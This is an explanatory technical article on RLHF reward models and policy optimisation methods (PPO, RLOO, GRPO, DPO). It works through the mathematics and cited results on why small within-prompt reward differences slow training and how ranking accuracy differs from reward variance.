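# Weak within-prompt reward differences in RLHF: effects on PPO and DPO training

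## How reward models, PPO and DPO work

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. People compare responses to the same prompt and say which they prefer, which is often easier than writing a good response. A second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to give any response a numerical score. Further training then shifts the language model towards responses that score highly.

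Scores affect this training only through differences between responses to the same prompt. A reward model can therefore agree well with human ratings across many prompts and still provide a poor training signal, because that agreement may come almost entirely from distinguishing prompts with good responses from prompts with bad ones.

### From demonstrations to a trained policy

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In reinforcement learning, the model's distribution over responses is called a policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$.

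*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT project, which set the three-stage pattern that most later work follows. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the developers trained GPT-3 to imitate responses that hired labellers had written, using about 13,000 prompts. In the second, labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts, and the developers trained the reward model on the pairs from each ranking, which number six for four responses and 36 for nine. The reward model started as a copy of the fine-tuned language model, but with an output layer that gives a single number instead of predicting the next token. In the third stage, the policy generated responses to 31,000 prompts that had no human labels, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy.

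InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so a reward model that fitted their labels perfectly would still have fitted many judgements that a second labeller would have reversed.

### What preference pairs fix and what they leave free

To turn comparisons into scores, developers need an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive it from a simple account of a rater who perceives each response's reward plus some random error and picks whichever total is larger. If the errors are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution, the probability that the rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

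$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The difference between two responses' scores is therefore the predicted log odds that raters prefer the higher-scoring one. A gap of 2 corresponds to an 88% chance that they choose it, a gap of 1 to 73%, and a gap of 0.1 to 52.5%. A small gap is not necessarily a fault in the reward model, since two responses are sometimes about equally good.

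Training picks the scores that make the observed choices most probable. With $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss is

$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

This is ordinary logistic regression on score differences. Now add a constant to every score for a prompt, and let the constant differ from prompt to prompt in any way at all, so that $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, and so

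$$r'(x,y_w) - r'(x,y_l) = r(x,y_w) + c(x) - r(x,y_l) - c(x) = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l).$$

Adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt does not change the reward model's loss. Preference data therefore determine only the differences between a prompt's scores, not their level. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states this result as a proposition and concludes that a reward model is not an absolute measuring device. InstructGPT's developers set the overall level by adding a bias that gave the labellers' demonstrations an average score of zero. The bias was one constant for the whole model, so it did not change the levels of individual prompts relative to one another.

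A trained network still gives every prompt some level, as a by-product of its starting weights and of whatever it has learned about prompts in general. That level may be informative, but the Bradley–Terry loss does not correct it.

Training on numerical ratings, by contrast, can fix the level of a reward model's scores for each prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, split the squared error on a group of responses to one prompt into two terms: the spread of the errors around their average, and the squared gap between the average score and the average rating. The second term fixes the level. They trained otherwise identical models with and without it. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model trained without the level term ordered slightly more pairs correctly (76.1% against 75.3%). But when each model's scores were used to select the top 30% of responses from all prompts together,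 the model with the level term chose a set that people had rated 0.118 points higher on a scale from 0 to 4. Of these two tasks, ordering responses within a prompt is the one that matters for training a policy.

### The objective

The policy does not simply maximise its score. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the standard objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big].$$

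Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, normally the model after supervised fine-tuning. The KL divergence measures how far the trained policy has moved from it, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring responses. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that many developers who train models for reasoning with rewards that a program can check now omit the penalty.

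If the policy could take any form whatever, this objective would have an exact solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Under the best policy, each response's probability is its reference probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the score, then divided by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Adding a prompt constant $c(x)$ to the score multiplies the numerator and $Z(x)$ by the same factor, which cancels. All reward functions that can't be distinguished using preference data therefore have the same best policy.

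Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another shows what is left:

$$\frac{\pi^{*}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^{*}(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right).$$

The within-prompt reward difference divided by $\beta$ determines how far the odds between two responses should move. With $\beta = 0.1$, a difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 22,000, a difference of 0.1 by 2.7, and a difference of 0.01 by only 1.1. Whether a reward difference is small therefore depends on the penalty coefficient $\beta$.

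### How scores become advantages

Nobody can compute the exact solution for a real language model, because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response. Policy-gradient methods approach it by sampling. In their simplest form, called REINFORCE, the policy writes a response and the update raises that response's log-probability in proportion to its score:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big].$$

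This works on average but is inefficient. If every score for a prompt is near 5, the update raises the probability of every sampled response, including bad ones, and the policy improves only because better ones get slightly more weight. The remedy is to subtract from each score a baseline that does not depend on the sampled response. The difference, called the advantage, then weights the response in the update.

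*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that subtracting a baseline doesn't change the expected update. Any constant multiplies the term $\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\nabla\log\pi(y \mid x)$, which equals $\nabla\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)$. This gradient is zero because probabilities always sum to one. For the same reason, the free constant $c(x)$ doesn't affect the expected update, but it does add noise to any update computed from a few samples. The three main methods differ mainly in how they estimate the baseline that removes this noise.

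**PPO.** *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation for simulated robots and video games. PPO gets its baseline from a critic, a second network trained alongside the policy. For a language model, one round goes as follows.

1. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each finished response. The last token receives that score, and every token receives a penalty of $-\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, its share of the KL term.
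3. At each token, the critic estimates from the prompt and the text so far how much reward is still to come. Call this estimate $V(s_t)$.
4. The algorithm computes the surprise at each token, $\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, and adds up the later surprises with shrinking weights to get the advantage, $\hat A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots$ If $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ both equal 1, the sum collapses to the reward that actually followed minus the critic's estimate.
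5. The policy takes several gradient steps on the batch, and the critic trains towards the returns that the batch produced.

Repeated steps on old samples can carry a policy too far, so PPO limits them by clipping. Let $\rho_t$ be the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the policy wrote it. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big).$$

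With the common setting $\epsilon = 0.2$, once a token with a positive advantage has become 20% more probable, clipping removes the incentive to raise it further on that batch. On Schulman and colleagues' robot tasks, the average normalised score was 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty. Clipping seems to matter much less for language models. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) found that clipping took effect less than 5% of the time in its RLHF runs and that removing it did no meaningful harm. It also found that the training reward fell steadily as $\lambda$ was lowered, which reduces noise but adds bias. Both results suggest that noisy gradients were not the main obstacle in that setting, where training started from a fine-tuned model that concentrated its probability on a few tokens. It remains unclear whether the same holds with a reward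 model that barely separates the responses.

The critic matters more for within-prompt differences than clipping does. If $\lambda$ is 1 and the critic's estimate for a prompt is two points too low, the advantage of every response to that prompt is two points too high. A real difference of 0.1 between two responses is then hard to detect until many samples have averaged the error away. Rafailov and colleagues make the related argument that the prompt-only part of the reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but failing to subtract it can make the gradient unstable, and a critic that has to learn it can be hard to train.

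**RLOO.** REINFORCE leave-one-out does away with the critic. Ahmadian and colleagues treat the whole response as one action, sample $G$ responses to the same prompt, and compare each with the average of the others:

$$\hat A_j = r_j - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{i \neq j} r_i.$$

Leaving out the response's own score keeps the baseline independent of that response, so the gradient estimate is unbiased. A constant added to every score for a prompt appears once in $r_j$ and once in the average, so it cancels in every update. In Ahmadian and colleagues' version, $r_j$ already includes the KL penalty.

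**GRPO.** Group relative policy optimisation comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The developers wanted to save the memory that a critic takes up, and they doubted that a critic could be accurate at every token when only the last one earns a score. GRPO also samples a group of responses to each prompt (64 in DeepSeek's runs), but it subtracts the mean of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

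$$\hat A_j = \frac{r_j - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Every token of the response receives this one number. The update then uses PPO's clipping, with the KL penalty as a separate term in the loss.

Subtracting the group mean is almost the same as what RLOO does, since RLOO's advantage is $G/(G-1)$ times the distance from the group mean, a factor of 1.016 for a group of 64. The textbook therefore attributes the practical difference between the methods to where they apply the KL penalty and whether they use clipping. Shen and colleagues attribute it to the division by the standard deviation, which is a more useful description when reward differences are small. *OR Else* (2026) points out that clipping and advantages can be chosen separately, so a developer can combine RLOO's advantages with PPO's clipping.

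Four example responses to one prompt illustrate the effect of the division, which is called group normalisation. Their scores are well separated in the first case, and in the second every difference between them is a hundredth as large.

| Wide scores | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage | Narrow scores | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2.67 | 1.63 | 5.02 | 0.027 | 1.63 |
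| 5 | 0 | 0 | 5.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −1.33 | −0.82 | 4.99 | −0.013 | −0.82 |
| 4 | −1.33 | −0.82 | 4.99 | −0.013 | −0.82 |

RLOO's advantages shrink as the gaps between scores shrink, but GRPO's do not, so a gap of 0.02 that might be only reward model error gets the same weight as a gap of 2. When all the scores in a group are equal, GRPO's formula would divide by zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator.

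### How DPO does without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the policy on preference pairs directly. It needs no separate reward model and samples nothing during training. The derivation starts from the exact solution above. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

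Any reward function can therefore be read off from its own best policy, apart from the term $\beta\log Z(x)$, which nobody can compute. But that term depends on the prompt alone. In the difference between two responses it appears twice with opposite signs:

$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

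The Bradley–Terry loss uses nothing except this difference. Substituting the right-hand side into it, with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^{*}$, gives the DPO loss:

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

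So DPO works because of the same freedom that leaves a reward model's levels undetermined. The quantity inside $\sigma$ is the implicit margin, the difference between the two responses' rewards as defined by the policy's own probabilities. If a separate reward model has also scored the pair, the difference between its scores is the explicit margin. The DPO loss depends on which response won but not on the explicit margin, which affects training only if whoever builds the dataset uses it to choose the pairs.

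PPO, RLOO and GRPO learn from on-policy responses, meaning ones the policy has just written. DPO as first proposed learns from a fixed dataset. Early results conflict on which approach trains better models. Rafailov and colleagues measured win rates of 61% for DPO and 57% for PPO on summarising Reddit posts, while Ahmadian and colleagues found that RLOO outperformed both across their datasets.

### Prompt means and deviations

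The algebra above suggests dividing every score into two parts,

$$r(x,y) = m(x) + d(x,y),$$

where $m(x)$ is the average score of the policy's responses to prompt $x$ and $d(x,y)$ is the deviation of one response from that average. Differences in $m$ from prompt to prompt are between-prompt variation. RLOO and GRPO remove $m$ exactly, DPO never contains it, and PPO removes it as well as its critic allows. The policy learns from $d$.

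Ranking accuracy and reward variance are common measures of different properties of $d$. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs that the reward model puts in the right order, so it depends only on which deviation in each pair is larger. Reward variance is the average of $d^2$ over the policy's responses to a prompt. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that it equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two independently sampled responses. Squeezing a prompt's scores together, as in the table, can therefore make reward variance arbitrarily small while leaving ranking accuracy unchanged.

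A correlation computed over many prompts at once measures neither of these, because it mixes $m$ and $d$. Consider two prompts with two responses each, where the proxy score is the score that training uses.

| Prompt | Response | True quality | Proxy score | RLOO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | first | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| A | second | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| B | first | 8 | 9 | +1 |
| B | second | 9 | 8 | −1 |

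Both columns of scores average 5. The products of their deviations from 5 add up to 48, and the squared deviations add up to 50 in each column, so the correlation is 48/50, or 0.96. The reward model ranks both pairs backwards, even though a correlation this high would look excellent on most validation charts. Of the sum of 48, the difference between the prompts contributes 49 and the differences within the prompts contribute −1. Subtracting each prompt's mean from both columns leaves only the within-prompt differences, and their correlation is −1. Training on these scores would make the policy worse on both prompts, because the worse response to each has the positive advantage.

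The overall correlation can also change without affecting anything that training uses. Subtracting 7 from both of prompt B's proxy scores lowers the correlation from 0.96 to −0.14 but leaves the Bradley–Terry loss and every advantage unchanged.

Reversed rankings on every prompt are an extreme case, chosen for easy arithmetic. A more common problem is a reward model whose deviations mostly have the right sign but are small, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that a large part of the variation in released models' scores lies between prompts. Small deviations can slow training because they give the policy only a weak signal, and Razin and colleagues prove a limit on how fast the policy can then improve. Scaling the deviations up also magnifies the reward model's errors, which can make training noisy.

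## Theory: why small reward differences slow policy-gradient training

If a reward model gives nearly equal scores to every response the policy is likely to write for a prompt, the policy gradient for that prompt is close to zero, even when all of those responses are bad. A few lines of algebra prove this for a single prompt. It is harder to work out how much longer training takes and whether the delay matters, since a developer can often compensate for small reward differences with a higher learning rate or a weaker KL penalty.

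### The gradient as a covariance

Write $J_x = \mathbb{E}_y[r(x,y)]$ for the policy's expected reward on prompt $x$. REINFORCE gives its gradient as

$$\nabla J_x = \mathbb{E}_y\big[r(x,y)\,g(x,y)\big], \qquad g(x,y) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

Statisticians call $g$ the score function, although it has nothing to do with a reward model's scores. It has one entry for each parameter of the policy, and it points in the direction that raises the response's probability fastest. Its average over the policy's own responses is zero, so subtracting the prompt's mean reward $m(x)$ changes nothing, as with any baseline, and

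$$\nabla J_x = \mathbb{E}_y\big[(r(x,y) - m(x))\,g(x,y)\big] = \mathrm{Cov}_y(r, g).$$

Each entry of the gradient is the covariance between the reward and one entry of the score function. Training changes a parameter only if the responses that become more likely as the parameter increases tend to have different rewards from the prompt's other responses. Adding a constant to every reward for the prompt does not change the covariance, so the gradient depends only on the deviations $d(x,y)$.

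By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a covariance can't be larger than the product of the two standard deviations. With $\sigma_r(x)$ for the standard deviation of the reward over the policy's responses to the prompt (the square root of the reward variance), this gives

$$\|\nabla J_x\| \;\le\; \sigma_r(x)\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_y\|g(x,y)\|^2}.$$

The second factor depends on the policy and not on the reward.

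For example, suppose a policy has only two possible responses and produces the better one with probability $p = \sigma(\theta)$. If the better response's reward is higher by $\Delta$, the gradient of the expected reward with respect to $\theta$ is $p(1-p)\Delta$, and the reward variance is $p(1-p)\Delta^2$.

| Probability of the better response | Score gap | Gradient | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
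| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |

Reward variance can be small because the reward model gives the responses similar scores (second row) or because the policy almost never writes the better response (third row). These causes need different remedies, because rescaling the scores does not make a rare response common.

The inequality gives only an upper bound on the gradient's size. Suppose a policy has one parameter $\theta$ and three responses, whose log-probabilities are $\theta$, $0$ and $-\theta$ up to a shared constant. At $\theta = 0$, each response has probability 1/3 and the score function takes the values 1, 0 and −1. If the rewards are 1, 0 and 1, their variance is 2/9, but the gradient is zero because raising $\theta$ shifts probability from the third response to the first, which has the same reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning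 with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) uses the Cauchy–Schwarz bound to justify a loss that spreads out a learned cost function, and infers that the policy will receive a more informative gradient. The bound doesn't support that conclusion on its own, because raising an upper bound on the gradient doesn't necessarily make the gradient larger.

A smaller gradient can have the same signal-to-noise ratio as a larger one. When the baseline equals the prompt's mean reward, each sampled response contributes $d(x,y)\,g(x,y)$ to the update. If every deviation $d(x,y)$ shrinks tenfold, the mean and standard deviation of these contributions also shrink tenfold, and a learning rate ten times higher restores the original updates exactly. Small reward differences do harm when something else in the update does not shrink with them: the gradients from other prompts, the KL penalty, random error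 in the reward model, or the error of PPO's critic.

### Vanishing gradients in language models

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a version of the bound for policies that pick each token with a softmax, as language models do. For rewards between −1 and 1, their Theorem 1 states that

$$\|\nabla J_x\| \;\le\; 6\,T\,M\,\sigma_r(x)^{2/3}.$$

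Here $T$ is the response length in tokens, and $M$ measures how strongly a small change in the parameters can alter the logits, the numbers that the softmax turns into token probabilities. The bound holds whatever the expected reward is, so the gradient vanishes whether the likely responses to a prompt are all equally bad or all equally good.

The exponent of 2/3 makes this bound looser than necessary. The score function $g$ of a response is a sum of one term per token, and each term has mean zero given the text before it. The terms are therefore uncorrelated, so $\mathbb{E}\|g\|^2 \le T M^2$, and Cauchy–Schwarz gives $\|\nabla J_x\| \le \sqrt{T}\,M\,\sigma_r(x)$. At $\sigma_r = 0.01$, the factor that depends on the reward is 0.046 in the published bound and 0.01 in the bound derived here.

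PPO doesn't escape the problem. It maximises a clipped objective instead of the expected reward, but at the start of each round the current policy is the same as the policy that wrote the responses, and the two gradients coincide. A proposition in the same paper limits how far they can drift apart during the round:

$$\|\nabla J_x^{\mathrm{PPO}} - \nabla J_x\| \;\le\; \frac{12\,T\,M}{\epsilon}\,\mathrm{TV},$$

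where $\epsilon$ is the clipping range and $\mathrm{TV}$ is the total variation distance between the two policies (half the sum of the absolute differences in their probabilities). As long as that distance stays small, a prompt with a small reward standard deviation has a small PPO gradient too. The paper proves a similar result for the version of PPO that uses a KL penalty in place of clipping. Both results assume that the advantage is exactly the reward minus the prompt's true mean, in other words that the critic makes no errors.

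Adam, the usual optimiser, restores most of the step size when reward differences are small on every prompt, but it does not correct the imbalance when they are small on only some prompts. It divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of the recent size of its gradient, so tiny gradients can still produce steps of normal size. However, it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, not that of each prompt. Suppose a batch holds one prompt with a reward standard deviation of 1 and another with 0.01, and the prompts are otherwise alike. The second contributes about 1% as much as the first, both before and after the rescaling.

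Experiments by Razin and colleagues in 2023 fit this account. On NarrativeQA, a dataset of questions about passages of text, PPO with Adam reached an average training reward of 0.101. Learning rates 10, 100 and 1,000 times higher gave 0.012, 0.053 and 0.039. Very high learning rates can ruin training for other reasons, so this comparison doesn't isolate the cause. Supervised fine-tuning before PPO raised the reward to 0.537 and greatly reduced the number of prompts with almost no reward variance.

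A second set of experiments comes closer to doing so. The researchers turned three small classification tasks into reinforcement learning problems, with the class labels as the possible responses. With so few responses they could compute the exact gradient, which removed sampling noise and any failure to explore. They first trained each model to spread its probability over several labels per example, and then rewarded a single label with 1 and all others with −1. For some examples, the model had learned to give the rewarded label very low probability, so nearly everything it was likely to output scored −1. Reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward on those examples in a reasonable time, but succeeded on the rest. Supervised fine-tuning quickly solved both groups. Reward variance was low in these experiments because good responses were rare, not because a reward model gave different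 responses similar scores. The language models in the study were also small, and none of the rewards came from human feedback.

### How much longer training takes

A small gradient at the start doesn't prove that training will be slow, because the gradient might grow quickly after a few steps. Razin and colleagues closed this gap in 2025. Their Theorem 1 concerns gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps and exact gradients, in which time corresponds to the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Let $\bar v$ be the reward variance of the initial policy, averaged over the training prompts, and let $t_a$ be the time until the expected reward on some prompt has risen by $a$. With rewards between −1 and 1, the full version of the theorem gives

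$$t_a \;\ge\; \frac{\min\{1-e^{-a/9},\; 1-e^{-7/(3\beta)}\}}{8\,T^2 M^2}\;\bar v^{\,-1/3},$$

where $M$ now stands for the largest value of the same sensitivity during the period in question. The reward that rises by $a$ can be the proxy or the gold reward, and the prompt need not be in the training set. The proof shows that when reward variance is low, the higher derivatives of the objective are small as well as the gradient. The gradient therefore can't grow fast, the parameters stay close to where they started, and no expected reward can change much.

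A thousandfold smaller variance raises this bound tenfold, because the cube root of 1,000 is 10. The actual delay can be much longer, depending on why the variance is small. If a reward model multiplies every difference by the same factor $c$ and there is no KL penalty, gradient flow follows the same path at $c$ times the speed. This multiplies the variance by $c^2$ and the training time by $1/c$, so a thousandfold smaller variance makes training about 32 times as long. The delay is worse when the variance is small because the correct answer is rare. For linear models with rewards of 1 and −1, Razin and colleagues proved in 2023 that the time until the correct answer becomes the most probable one grows at least as fast as $1/\sigma_r^2$. With supervised fine-tuning, this time grows only with the logarithm of $1/\sigma_r$.

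| Setting | Growth of training time with variance $v$ | Effect of a thousandfold smaller variance |
|---|---|---|
| Any softmax policy, any cause of low variance | at least $v^{-1/3}$ | lower bound rises 10 times |
| All differences shrink by one factor, no KL penalty | exactly $v^{-1/2}$ | training takes 32 times as long |
| Linear model that rarely gives the correct answer | at least $v^{-1}$ | lower bound rises 1,000 times |

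The theorem is general but much less useful for prediction. With responses of 500 tokens, the factor $1/(8T^2)$ is one two-millionth, so developers can't use the bound to estimate how many steps training will take. The bound also changes little over realistic ranges of variance. The reward models that Razin and colleagues later compared in training had variances between 0.111 and 0.630, and the bound differs by a factor of only 1.8 across that range. Because the bound uses the average over prompts, a few prompts with high variance can make it uninformative about all the others. The researchers also note that $M$ might in theory grow enough during training to offset low variance, although they saw no sign of this in their experiments.

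### What high variance does and does not guarantee

A lower bound on training time rules out fast training when reward variance is low, but it doesn't guarantee fast training when variance is high. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows how a policy can start with high variance and then lose it. In the paper's simplest setting, each response's logit changes at a rate equal to the response's probability times its advantage, so a common response that is slightly better than average can gain faster than a rare one that is excellent.

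Suppose a policy writes a poor response (reward 0) with probability 0.69, a mediocre one (reward 0.5) with probability 0.30 and an excellent one (reward 1) with probability 0.01. The mean reward is 0.16, so the mediocre response has an advantage of 0.34 and the excellent one 0.84. Multiplied by the responses' probabilities, these become 0.102 and 0.0084, so the push towards the mediocre response is about twelve times as strong. The reward variance is 0.059. If the policy later writes the mediocre response 98% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, the variance falls to 0.005 and further progress is slow.

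Shang and colleagues prove that a policy can stall at a mediocre response for an arbitrarily long time. Their proof covers a single prompt, exact gradients and policies whose logits are linear in the parameters. A proxy reward that wrongly gives the mediocre response a low score can therefore raise true quality faster than the true reward would, because it keeps the policy from settling on that response. Initial reward variance is thus a poor predictor of later training progress, and the size of a reward model's errors matters less than which responses they affect.

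Leng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MMR1*, offer a guarantee in the opposite direction. Their variance–progress theorem concerns one REINFORCE step on one prompt, with learning rate $\eta$ and the prompt's mean reward as the baseline. If the step is small enough, the expected gain on that prompt satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gain}] \;\ge\; \frac{\eta\,c}{4}\,\mathrm{Var}_y[r(x,y)].$$

If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, its variance is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of correct answers. The guaranteed gain is then about 25 times larger for a prompt the policy solves half the time than for one it solves 1% of the time.

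The theorem assumes much of this conclusion. Besides smoothness, it requires that $\|\nabla J_x\|^2 \ge c\,\mathrm{Var}_y[r]$ for some positive constant $c$, so it assumes that variance produces a gradient and proves that the gradient produces progress. Leng and colleagues describe this requirement as a mild consequence of a positive definite Fisher information matrix, $\mathbb{E}[g g^{\top}]$, which means roughly that every change to the parameters alters the policy. The policy with three responses and one parameter is a counterexample. Its Fisher information is 2/3 and its reward variance is 2/9, but its gradient is zero. Any language model has far more possible responses than parameters, so some rewards vary across its responses but produce no gradient. Real rewards probably do produce one, since good responses to a prompt tend to share features that the policy can learn, but this is an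 empirical claim that the theorem doesn't establish.

### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Theorem 2 of Razin and colleagues (2025) formally separates ranking accuracy from reward variance. It again assumes gradient flow and applies to tabular policies, in which every response to every prompt has its own adjustable logit. For any initial policy $\pi$, there is a reward model that ranks every pair correctly, but training with it takes arbitrarily long to raise the gold reward by a given amount. There is also a reward model that ranks almost every pair wrongly, and training with it achieves the same increase in a time of order $1/\pi(y^{+} \mid x)$, where $y^{+}$ is a response good enough to provide that increase.

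The slow reward model ranks responses correctly but gives almost the same score to every response the policy has an appreciable probability of producing, so the lower bound on training time applies. The fast reward model scores $y^{+}$ far above everything else and ranks the remaining responses in reverse order. With $N$ possible responses, only the pairs that contain $y^{+}$ can be ranked correctly, so its accuracy is at most $2/N$, or 0.2% for 1,000 responses. The policy still improves quickly because it learns to produce $y^{+}$, which is a good response. This half of the theorem also requires a sufficiently weak KL penalty.

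The theorem's general version covers almost any pair of accuracy levels, and at nearly every level training is fast with some reward models and slow with others, so the theorem doesn't imply that accuracy is harmful. The slow model could even be the gold reward multiplied by 0.001, in which case a higher learning rate and a smaller $\beta$ would fix the problem. The problem is more serious when a reward model separates responses widely in regions the policy never visits and hardly at all among the responses the policy writes. Changing the overall scale of the scores doesn't correct that imbalance. Accuracy matters more when the scores aren't used for training, as in best-of-n, which keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ sampled responses. There, the researchers prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, however close together its scores are.

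Theorem 3 extends the argument to two policies. It uses two good responses and two reward models, each of which gives a high score to a different one of the responses and the same low score to everything else. A policy that often generates the first response but almost never the second will learn quickly from the reward model that scores the first highly, and arbitrarily slowly from the other. The result is reversed for a policy that often generates the second response but almost never the first. Both policies start with the same expected gold reward. Reward variance therefore depends on both the reward model and the policy, so a leaderboard that ranks reward models without reference to any policy can't measure it. Theorems 2 and 3 state only that such reward models exist, and their constructions are deliberately extreme, so experiments are needed to find out how often real reward models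 behave this way.

### True gain for a given amount of KL divergence

The results so far concern speed. A separate question is where training ends up if it runs to completion, and for the KL-regularised objective the exact solution answers it. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) uses the same solution as its model of the trained policy. Let $q(x,y)$ be the true quality of a response, let $r$ be the proxy reward, and write $s = 1/\beta$. As $s$ grows from zero, the policy

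$$\pi_s(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{s\,r(x,y)}}{Z_s(x)}$$

moves away from the reference policy. Differentiating the expected quality with respect to $s$ gives a covariance once more:

$$\frac{d}{ds}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_s}[q] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_s}(q, r).$$

The KL divergence from the reference policy is $s\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_s}[r] - \log Z_s$, and its derivative is $s\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_s}(r)$. If the policy doesn't move far, the covariance and the variance stay close to their values under the reference policy, and integrating from zero to $1/\beta$ gives

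$$\text{true gain} \approx \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(q,r)}{\beta} = \frac{\rho\,\sigma_q\,\sigma_r}{\beta}, \qquad \mathrm{KL} \approx \frac{\sigma_r^2}{2\beta^2},$$

where $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_r$ are the within-prompt standard deviations of true quality and proxy reward, and $\rho$ is the within-prompt correlation. For a KL budget $D$, the second formula gives $\sigma_r/\beta = \sqrt{2D}$. Substituting this into the first yields

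$$\text{true gain} \;\approx\; \rho\,\sigma_q\,\sqrt{2D}.$$

The formula does not depend on the spread of the proxy reward. It also holds for a set of prompts if the variances and covariances are averaged over the prompts, in which case $\rho$ is the correlation after subtracting each prompt's mean from both $q$ and $r$. If $q$ and $r$ are jointly normal under the reference policy, the results are exact for steps of any size. Real scores are not jointly normal, especially in the upper tail, where strong optimisation takes the policy, so the formula is only a rough guide for large $D$.

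*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) gives a realistic value of $\rho$. An LLM judge scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts, and its scores had an overall correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels but a within-prompt correlation of only 0.27. At $D = 0.5$ the factor $\sqrt{2D}$ equals 1, so optimising a proxy with $\rho = 0.27$ raises true quality by 0.27 within-prompt standard deviations, compared with one standard deviation for a perfect proxy. A developer who mistakenly used the overall correlation would expect a gain of 0.47. To match the perfect proxy's gain, the imperfect one would need a KL divergence of $0.5/0.27^2$, or about 6.9, well outside the range where the approximation is safe.

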